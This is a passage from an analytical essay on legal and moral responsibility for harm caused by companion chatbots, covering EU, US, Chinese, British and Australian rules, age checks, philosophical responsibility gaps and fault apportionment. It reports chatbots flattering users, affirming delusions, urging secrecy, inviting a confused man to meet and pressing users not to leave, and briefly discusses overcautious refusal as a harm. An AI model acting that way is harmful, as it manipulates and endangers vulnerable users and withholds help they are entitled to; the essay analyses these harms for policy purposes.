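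In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to young people, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law or require new safeguards. They could still matter in court because they put the companies on notice of the FTC's concerns.

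### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act has banned some practices since February 2025. One of the bans concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people, and a regulator must establish four things:

1. A company placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that results from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
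3. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort the behaviour of that person, or of someone in the vulnerable group.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

Any chatbot on sale easily meets the first condition. The second covers old age as well as youth, and disability can include long-term mental or intellectual impairment, so a person with dementia or chronic psychosis could qualify. However, the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 treat loneliness as something anyone may experience, not as a specific social or economic situation. A lonely adult may have to rely instead on a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques.

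The word "exploits" will probably cause the most dispute. A company could argue that a chatbot that flatters everyone does not exploit anyone's vulnerability. That argument would be harder to make about a companion chatbot that presses a user to meet after learning that the user is confused.

Under the third condition, the effect on the user's behaviour is enough, so a regulator need not prove that anyone intended to distort it. Bue's journey and Jonas's flight would both be relevant behaviour. The fourth condition requires significant harm, so a user who only spends too many evenings with a companion chatbot might not meet it. It also protects people other than the user, such as Suzanne Adams. ChatGPT had encouraged her son to suspect her.

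A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not compensate the injured person, who has to bring a separate claim.

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people such a claim. It applies through each member state's own legislation to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. If a company substantially modifies an older chatbot after that date, for example through a major update, the new rules can apply to the modified version.

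The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. This only partly settles a question that Character Technologies disputed in the Garcia case, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. An operator might still argue that Wren's replies were information, and Jonas's parents would answer that the defect lay in the system that generated them.

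It also covers psychological injury if doctors recognise the condition. A psychotic episode would count, while sadness at losing a companion would probably not. Jonas could claim for his physical injuries from the fall either way.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, including the particular needs of its intended users. A companion chatbot for older people might therefore need to be safe for users who forget that it is a program.

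The directive then eases the burden of proof in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or chat logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
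- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. The last presumption may help most in countries whose courts ordinarily require near certainty. Jonas's parents could use the chat log, tests of Wren and published experiments to argue that the replies probably strengthened his belief. The operator could respond with medical evidence that his illness had begun earlier. An American court would hear much the same evidence, but without a presumption in the parents' favour.

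### Italy's action against Replika

European regulators have also used data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had processed users' data without a proper legal basis, had not adequately informed them about the processing and had not checked their ages, although Luka said it excluded minors.

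The authority did not have to prove that Replika had made any particular user ill, so the case is useful for preventing harm but much less useful as evidence that the chatbot caused any.

### China, the United Kingdom and Australia

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and these paid unusual attention to older users. The draft told providers to:

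- collect details of a guardian or emergency contact when minors and older people register;
- notify an older user's emergency contact if the user's life, health or property is in danger;
- offer older users a route to psychological or emergency help;
- refrain from imitating an older user's relatives or other people close to them.

Under the draft rules, a human would take over the conversation if a user of any age explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and the service would suggest a break to any user after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. A final text may differ from the draft.

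The ban on imitating relatives could protect a woman with dementia from a chatbot that promises a visit from her dead husband. It would also stop a healthy eighty-year-old from choosing to talk to a simulation of a dead spouse, though it is no easier to imitate a sixteen-year-old's grandfather without doing harm. Emergency contacts raise a similar problem, because an older person may not want their children to know what they tell a chatbot. An emergency contact feature that users could switch on in advance would protect some people while intruding less on others' privacy.

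The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for search engines and services where users share material with each other. It more clearly covers a platform where users publish their own characters than a private conversation with a single chatbot. In February 2026 the British government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change alone would not have protected Jonas, because much of what Wren wrote would not be illegal.

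Australia has gone further for children. Its industry codes, which apply to companion chatbots from March 2026, require services to keep minors away from sexual material and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services that risk exposing minors to this material must also check users' ages. Companies that breach the codes can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

### Age checks

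Any rule that treats minors differently depends on age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age. The simplest method is to ask users how old they are, but Jonas got past this by lying. A company can instead estimate age from a user's face or account activity, or verify it with an identity document.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when the user is active and what age they gave. Users it classifies as minors get a more restricted version, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company, for example with a selfie.

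In a hypothetical example, 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors. A system for detecting minors flags 90 of them and misses ten, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the adults, or 45 people. These adults make up a third of the 135 flagged users, and they must provide more personal data or accept a version made for children. Making the system more cautious would catch some of the ten missed minors but also flag more adults.

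Ambrose (2026) proposes a less intrusive system in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Parents would set a "child flag" once on a device, and apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for it. If Jonas's parents had set one, he could not have got past it by typing in a false birth date. But the flag is optional, and it would not protect a teenager whose parents never set it or who borrows someone else's phone.

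### Parental controls and limits on minors

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The parent does not normally see the conversations, which protects the teenager's privacy. The controls work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts and uses the linked account.

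Character.AI went further. In October 2025 it announced new age checks and said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, after a transition in which it limited their daily use. If Kentucky's attorney general is right about how the company applied the limits, a boy who, like Jonas, had given a false age would have noticed no change.

There is little public evidence that any of these measures prevents harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance by 65 to 80%. The company assessed its own chatbot's replies and did not measure the effect on users' health. A year later, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, its testers found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline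 or professional.

The two results are compatible if the update improved a poor baseline but left many failures. A company could test whether a safeguard helps by introducing it to randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing their outcomes. It would also have to count teenagers who switch to an app with weaker safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation suspects that many would, since companions that allow romantic role play are popular with teenagers.

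### The case for a statutory duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and operators. The duty would cover harm to minors and require companies to test for it and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are not enough because companies can quietly withdraw them and have a strong incentive to increase engagement. It cites leaked documents in which Meta described training chatbots to message users first to bring them back.

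The main advantage of a general duty over the state laws is flexibility. A list of banned outputs covers only the harms that legislators thought of, and most lists omit agreement with a delusion, as in Wren's case. A general duty would cover such agreement once research had made the harm foreseeable. It would also apply to the developer in Jonas's case, whom Connecticut's law leaves out.

A flexible legal duty is hard to predict, and a nervous company may react by refusing to discuss depression or sexuality with any teenager. Several practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study considered refusal itself harmful. The duty should therefore require companies to measure the harm from unnecessary refusals as well as from dangerous replies.

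Another objection is that these laws may restrict free expression. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and they have blocked some related rules. FPF mentions court orders against Virginia's default time limit for minors on social media and Colorado's social media health warnings. A law requiring chatbots to be honest about whether the user is talking to a person seems easier to defend than one restricting what teenagers may discuss with them.

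Ambrose warns that broad restrictions would also cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. A ban might take away something that worked for the English students who used AI for support and wanted no further help. But parental controls also have critics. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, opposes that bill for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A teenager whose parents are the problem may need a private place to ask for help.

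Ambrose also advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". This advice is harder to accept because flattery changed how people judged their own conduct in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

The objection that state rules are inconsistent is stronger for small companies than for large ones. By Ambrose's count, legislators had introduced nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. An operator in several states has to reconcile different definitions, reminder intervals and standards of knowledge. It can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, and FPF expects that some operators may show Connecticut's hourly notice to adults as well. A federal law could replace the state rules, but if it overrode them with weak duties, children in Connecticut would lose protection.

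### Lobbying and what the final laws left out

Companies have an interest in the definitions in these laws as well as the duties. They are trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt, according to the NPR investigation *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). An exemption for a popular general-purpose chatbot could matter more than any detail of the crisis protocol.

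According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier bill included independent audits and a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement. Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California, supported that bill, and an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it. Neither provision is in the final law. In Colorado, some advocates also thought the final version there did not go far enough, Murray reported for The Denver Post.

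This sequence does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, since legislators also had reason to worry about cost and constitutional challenges. Another New York bill, the New York Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, was still pending and had reached its third reading by August 2026. It would forbid companion features that it classifies as unsafe for minors.

### Little protection for impaired adults

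These laws protect adults with dementia or psychosis much less than they protect children. The four state laws in the table provide these adults with notices and a crisis protocol, and Connecticut's adds a safeguard against chatbots claiming to be human. Carers have no equivalent of the parental tools. The duty of care that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would also cover only minors.

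Some exemptions may widen the gap. Connecticut exempts chatbots from its companion rules if they are used only to support patient or resident care in a facility, unless they are marketed to consumers as companions. A care home could therefore give residents a friendly assistant that the rules don't cover, although other health and care laws would still apply.

Legislators have reasons for caution. Unlike turning 18, losing the ability to judge a chatbot's claims because of dementia does not happen on a known date. A system that looked for impairment in people's messages would create sensitive health data and would sometimes be wrong. Giving relatives control over an adult's conversations could also help an abusive son or daughter.

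Some protections work without identifying who is vulnerable. Connecticut already requires measures, for users of all ages, to prevent chatbots from falsely claiming to be human. Only for minors does it limit chatbots simulating distress when a user says goodbye, though De Freitas expects bereaved older people to be especially susceptible to this. Extending that limit to adults would require no age check or diagnosis, and healthy users could still talk to the same companion for as long as they liked.

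## How responsibility could be divided

People not covered by the new chatbot statutes can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. A court then has to divide responsibility among parties who can each blame someone else. Somebody has to pay for Jonas's injuries, even though the developer never saw his messages, the operator could not predict Wren's exact words, his parents may not have known that Wren existed, and Jonas had lied about his age.

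### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in such a case nobody may be responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly be blamed only for what they understood and could control. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

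A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or find another way to deal with harm that nobody controlled.

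This argument applies only partly to chatbots. Nobody chose Wren's sentences, and a long conversation makes the next reply harder to predict. But an operator can know that its chatbot tends to agree with frightened users without knowing what it will write to Jonas. Thompson (2017) similarly argues in *Designing Responsibility* that executives can be responsible for a mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Matthias's examples also include a cancer test for places without a pathologist, where going without the machine does serious harm. Delaying a companion chatbot for teenagers until its operator had tested it would do much less harm.

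In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that human choices shape an AI system at every stage. Investors and developers decide what training should reward, developers select the data, operators choose the audience and write the instructions, and users write the messages. After release, the companies decide whether to respond to signs of harm. Hilbert would trace an injury back through these choices and hold a party more responsible the more specific its intention and the more foreseeable the result.

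That would work well if Wren's persona instructions called for secrecy. It works less well for sycophancy, because a developer that rewards thumbs-up ratings intends to please users, not to confirm their delusions. In that case, the developer's knowledge of the risk matters more than its intent.

Other philosophers accept that there are responsibility gaps but disagree about whether they matter. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some are welcome, and Peter Königs argues that they need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

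Compensation may matter more to an injured user than blame. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. Without a similar arrangement for chatbots, Jonas's family would have to pay the hospital bill if nobody were found responsible.

### Many hands

Jonas's case may have too many responsible parties. When many people contribute to a bad result, it is hard to say who is responsible for it, which Thompson calls the problem of many hands. At OpenAI, for example, different people designed, tested and approved the GPT-4o update.

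Responsibility is harder to divide when one company builds on another's model. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a model's creator designs it for many purposes, while the company that adopts it has one in mind. If the model then causes harm, the creator can say that the adopting company used it unsuitably, and that company can say that nobody explained the model's limits. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult but possible to trace such harm to its source.

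The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability in 1996. Companies treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software makers use their terms of service to deny liability for software they own. Bugs are a more plausible excuse for a language model than for older software, since no developer can remove every error from it. But this is a better excuse for a single odd reply than for a failure that appears repeatedly in tests.

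Thompson also rejects the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. The operator might argue that Jonas would have found another companion app. If that excused this operator, it would excuse every other operator too, and nobody would be responsible.

Thompson proposes naming specific people in advance to look for structural faults and get them corrected. A chatbot company could give one person the authority to delay a launch when testers object, so that everyone would know whom to question if the company ignored a warning. That person would need both independence and inside knowledge, but the people who know a company best usually depend on it.

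### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also end up with whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The workers thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the workers had misleading information in the control room and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging.

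The person closest to a companion chatbot is usually a parent, a carer or the user. Thongbue Wongbandue's wife had hidden his phone and their son had called the police, but it is still easy to ask why she did not stop him from leaving. Meta could have changed how its chatbot "Big sis Billie" answered when he asked whether it was real.

Elish does not claim that the people nearest to an accident are always innocent. The workers at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Their share of the blame should depend on how much they could see and control, and so should a parent's or carer's.

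### Why the chatbot cannot take the blame

The law does not allow people or companies to shift responsibility to a chatbot. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which have neither. Every legal system that has ruled on the status of AI treats it as an object. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible subject, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal.

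A judgment against Wren would also achieve nothing, because Wren has no money to pay it. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with a shooting, in which the bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing.

This could change for some future systems. Alexander and her co-authors argue that the law may become incoherent if it keeps treating very advanced and independent AI systems as objects. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the separate problem of an AI agent that causes harm and has no identifiable owner. Neither argument applies well to today's companion chatbots, because a known company runs each one and earns money from it. If that company ran out of money, making the chatbot liable would not provide any more compensation for the victims.

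### Four tests for each party

Responsibility must therefore go to people and companies, and four tests can help to divide it. The first is control, the power to change how the chatbot behaves. The second is knowledge, which includes what a party should have found out. The third is benefit, which matters because it seems unfair for a company to keep the profits of an activity while others suffer the harm it causes. The fourth is the ability to prevent harm, which differs from control, since a parent cannot change Wren's replies but may be able to take away the phone.

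| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Ability to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High over the model, low over the persona | High for general risks, low for one user | Fees from operators | Can train and test a safer model |
| Operator | High | High, if it monitors conversations | Subscriptions, advertising or growth | Can change the persona and add safeguards |
| Investor | Low, unless it directs the company | Varies | A share of the company's growth | Can insist on safety work |
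| Parent | None over replies, some over access | Often low | Little | Greater for a young child than for a teenager |
| Carer | None over replies, some over access | Often some, from daily contact | Perhaps some rest | Limited by the person's own rights |
| Clinician | None | Knows the illness but seldom the chats | Little | Can ask, advise and treat |
| User | Some, through their own messages | Depends on age and health | Company, comfort or help | Depends on age and health |

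Operators bear the most responsibility under these tests. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, an added safeguard made most models much safer without retraining, so even an operator that rents its model can take steps to make it safer. In its defence, an operator can say that it does not know who is ill, that users ask for dramatic role play, and that the warmth that can harm some users comforts many others. It might also exclude lonely or unwell people if it had to pay whenever one of them came to harm. These defences weaken once the operator's own system has repeatedly flagged a user.

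Many members of the public seem to think that responsibility falls first on AI companies. Participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) often considered these companies best placed to deal with harms and most responsible for doing so, because "They built it." Only 11.6% thought that users should deal with some of the harms. Users of Character.AI were more divided in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). Some blamed the platform for unpleasant conversations, while others blamed the person who had created the character, or themselves.

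A character's creator is often another user, who can write a description but cannot add a crisis protocol. Someone who deliberately writes a character to encourage self-harm still deserves blame. The operator may share the blame because it decided to host the character.

The argument for holding developers responsible is that only they can correct sycophancy in the model itself, and one correction can protect the users of many apps. They also learn about general risks before small operators do. A developer can reply that it did not write Wren's persona and cannot supervise every customer. If it were liable for everything its customers built, it might refuse to serve small ones. A reasonable compromise is to expect more of a developer that knows its model will power a companion for teenagers. That developer could require safety tests in the contract and stop supplying operators that fail them.

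Investors often gain from growth without making any decisions about the product. Limited liability, which normally caps an investor's loss at the amount invested, encourages people to fund risky but useful businesses. The argument for holding investors liable beyond that amount is strongest when they supply technology, direct the design or press for longer sessions despite warnings. The claims against Google depended on this kind of involvement as well as its funding.

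Clinicians can ask patients about chatbots as they ask about alcohol or sleep. Asking might have revealed sooner why the 19-year-old in Abesadze and colleagues' review was not taking his tablets properly. But appointments are short, patients may not want to talk about a companion, and few doctors see the conversations. A clinician who recommends a particular chatbot has a stronger duty to know its risks and ask how the patient is getting on with it.

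Healthy adults make choices that deserve respect, and they bear some responsibility for those choices. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that users, designers and institutions must all help to limit misplaced trust and over-reliance. A user who spends hours defeating safeguards is more responsible than one who believes what the chatbot writes. It is less fair to expect everyone to check the answers. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had read a warning and still followed an advisor that was always wrong, and someone in a psychotic episode is even less able to check.

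### What a parent can be expected to do

Parents have a legal duty to look after their children, but that duty does not specify how closely they must supervise a child's use of chatbots. Hilbert cites a cyberbullying case that established a continuing duty to supervise once parents have notice of a child's harmful online conduct. The duty in that case protected other people from the child, so it is only a rough guide to protecting the child from a chatbot. But it also makes sense for a duty to supervise chatbot use to start once parents have notice of a problem.

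Before any sign of trouble, a parent can fairly be expected to know roughly which apps a young child uses, ask about them now and then, and set the basic controls. If the child stops sleeping or begins to talk of enemies, the parent should ask more questions, look at the phone if necessary and get help. The girl in Aquilina's case report spent five hours a night talking to a chatbot. A parent might notice the tiredness this causes without reading any messages.

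Parents cannot reasonably be expected to read thousands of messages or detect a risk that trained staff and software missed. Parents who work nights or struggle with technology are less able to use parental controls, so a rule that relied on those controls would protect their children least.

Companies have a good argument for holding parents to some standard, because a company cannot enforce a bedtime and parents might take less care if the law expected nothing of them. But if a company's chatbot advises a child to tell no one, the company has little right to complain that the parents did not know.

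The standard should also change with the child's age. Reading an eight-year-old's chats is ordinary supervision, but secretly reading a sixteen-year-old's may destroy the trust that would lead the teenager to ask for help. A parent could instead agree with the teenager on when to put the phone away at night and what would justify the parent looking at it.

### How a carer can protect an older person

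A carer has less authority over an older adult than a parent has over a child. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act defines capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An unwise choice alone does not show that someone lacks capacity. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider less restrictive options.

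In an invented case, Ruth is 82, has mild dementia and talks to a companion chatbot every evening. Her daughter finds this undignified, but that is no reason to stop it. Ruth may well be able to judge that she enjoys chatting about her garden, yet be unable to weigh up a request to send money or meet a stranger.

Ruth's daughter could begin by asking her what she likes about the chatbot and trying it with her. While Ruth can still decide, they could agree on a spending limit, on who should hear about any plan to meet someone, and on whether anyone may read the messages. These limits would prevent the most serious harms without restricting the evening conversations.

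Suppose Ruth later begins to wait at the door because the chatbot has promised a visit from her dead husband. If she can no longer understand the problem, her daughter could remove that character and offer other company at that time of day. Taking away the tablet would be more restrictive and might also cut Ruth off from her friends and music.

Even careful carers can fail to protect someone, as Bue's family did. Meta could far more easily have prevented the chatbot from inviting him. Paid carers can carry more responsibility than relatives, especially if a care home chooses the companion and gives it to residents. The home then has some of the operator's control, and should test the product and keep checking how residents react to it.

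### Negligence, strict liability and loyalty

The four tests do not determine which legal rule a court should apply. Negligence is the rule closest to ordinary blame. It rewards companies that test their products, and it can also apply to parents and clinicians. But families need a company's internal documents to prove carelessness, and they receive nothing if a careful company's chatbot injures someone.

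In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that courts can usually handle new technology with general rules such as these. Dickinson writes that legislators cannot predict where technology is going, and that large companies tend to influence laws made specially for them. Conway's order in the Garcia case partly supports this argument, because she applied existing Florida law to a chatbot. But the parties later settled, and a weakness of general rules is that they become clearer only when courts decide cases.

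Strict liability can apply even when no one was careless. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, notes that people have already argued for strict liability for algorithmic systems because of the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. The injured person would not have to find out which employee made the mistake, but would still have to prove the defect and, usually, that it caused the injury.

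A long-standing argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. If an app with a million subscribers caused $5 million of injuries a year, covering them would cost each subscriber $5 a year. But small operators might not find insurance, and higher prices could exclude some of the isolated people who benefit from chatbots. It is also hard to decide what counts as a defect in a product that gives every user different replies.

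A fiduciary duty would go further than either rule. Trustees and lawyers owe this duty to the people they serve, and it includes loyalty, which means putting those people's interests ahead of their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes this approach for chatbots designed to act like human advisers. These chatbots invite the trust that people place in an adviser, but currently come with little responsibility for avoiding conflicts of interest. The company would have to owe the duty, since a chatbot cannot owe one itself.

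A duty of loyalty would directly address the messages De Freitas found, in which chatbots pressed users not to leave. A company that kept lonely users talking for its own profit would breach the duty even if it had tested its product carefully. A court could order the company to change the design or, under the usual rules for fiduciaries, give up the profit.

It is hard to decide what loyalty to a lonely person requires. A loyal chatbot might encourage a user to call a friend, but one that kept doing so would annoy an adult who only wanted to talk. A teenager's interests may also conflict with the wishes of the parent who pays for the account. And a company could try to avoid the duty of loyalty by calling its chatbot entertainment, so the duty would have to depend on how the chatbot behaves.

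### How mock jurors moved the blame

Whichever rule applies, an American jury may have to state each party's fault as a percentage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people do this when AI is involved. They asked 199 Americans to each judge two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

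Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one.

Three participants started with the same division in the manuscript case but changed it in different ways:

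| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave all of the AI's share to the company. Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion. Participant C moved blame to the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share.

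The researchers measured the shift in blame in two ways. The first assumed that the company should take on the AI's entire share, and by that standard some blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). The second assumed that everyone's share should rise in proportion, and the victim or user received more than that in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people favour the company, because the higher one also includes people like participant B, who treated everyone alike.

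No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some participants may have changed their answers just because they thought again. Participants also decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

None of the four cases involved emotional companionship. In each case the victim and the user were different people, but someone harmed by a companion chatbot is usually both. Any blame shifted to the victim or the user would then reduce the same person's compensation. Jurors might feel more sympathy for a bereaved family than for an author whose manuscript leaked, or they might blame a user for confiding in a machine.

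In a final stage, the researchers explained to participants how the percentages would affect compensation, but few changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold. The researchers therefore propose that companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI should each be liable for the victim's whole award. They concede that this would not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

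### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose a companion chatbot contributes to an adult user's injury, and the loss is $100,000. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the user, 50% to the operator and 30% to the developer.

Under comparative fault, the user's 20% share of the fault reduces the award, so the user can recover $80,000. Many states bar the claim if the injured person's share reaches 50% or 51%, well above the user's share here. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault by the user generally bars the claim, so the user would get nothing.

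If the operator is insolvent and can pay nothing, the amount the user receives depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the user receives the developer's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $80,000 from the developer. The developer can then seek the operator's $50,000 share from the operator, but would recover nothing.

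| Rule | Operator can pay | Operator is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault with several liability | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Some American courts and statutes compromise by dividing the insolvent party's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The user has 20% of the fault and the developer has 30%, so they would bear 40% and 60% of the loss, and the user would receive $60,000. Other states apply joint and several liability only to a party with most of the fault, so a developer with 30% would owe $30,000.

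Joint and several liability protects the user if the operator goes bankrupt. It may seem harsh on a developer that must pay for another company's decisions, but the developer is better placed than the user to deal with the risk of bankruptcy. Before renting out the model, the developer can check the operator's finances or require the operator to carry insurance.

The award could be quite different for a child. American courts generally compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and many treat very young children as incapable of negligence. A small child with no share of the fault would receive $100,000, even in a state with contributory negligence. A court might assign Jonas, who is 15, a small share of the fault for giving a false age. If that share were 10%, he would recover $90,000 under comparative fault but could recover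 nothing under contributory negligence.

Courts are less consistent about adults with a mental disability. Some take the disability into account when they judge an injured person's own fault, while others apply the ordinary standard. Under that standard, a person with dementia could lose compensation for failing to notice something that the illness prevented them from noticing.

Blaming the parents can also cost a child money. Suppose the damages are $100,000 and the jury puts no fault on a small child but 20% on the parents, in a state that allows this. Under several liability, the two companies owe only $80,000, and the child could recover the rest only from the parents, whom some states protect from such claims. Under joint and several liability, the child could collect the whole $100,000 from either company.
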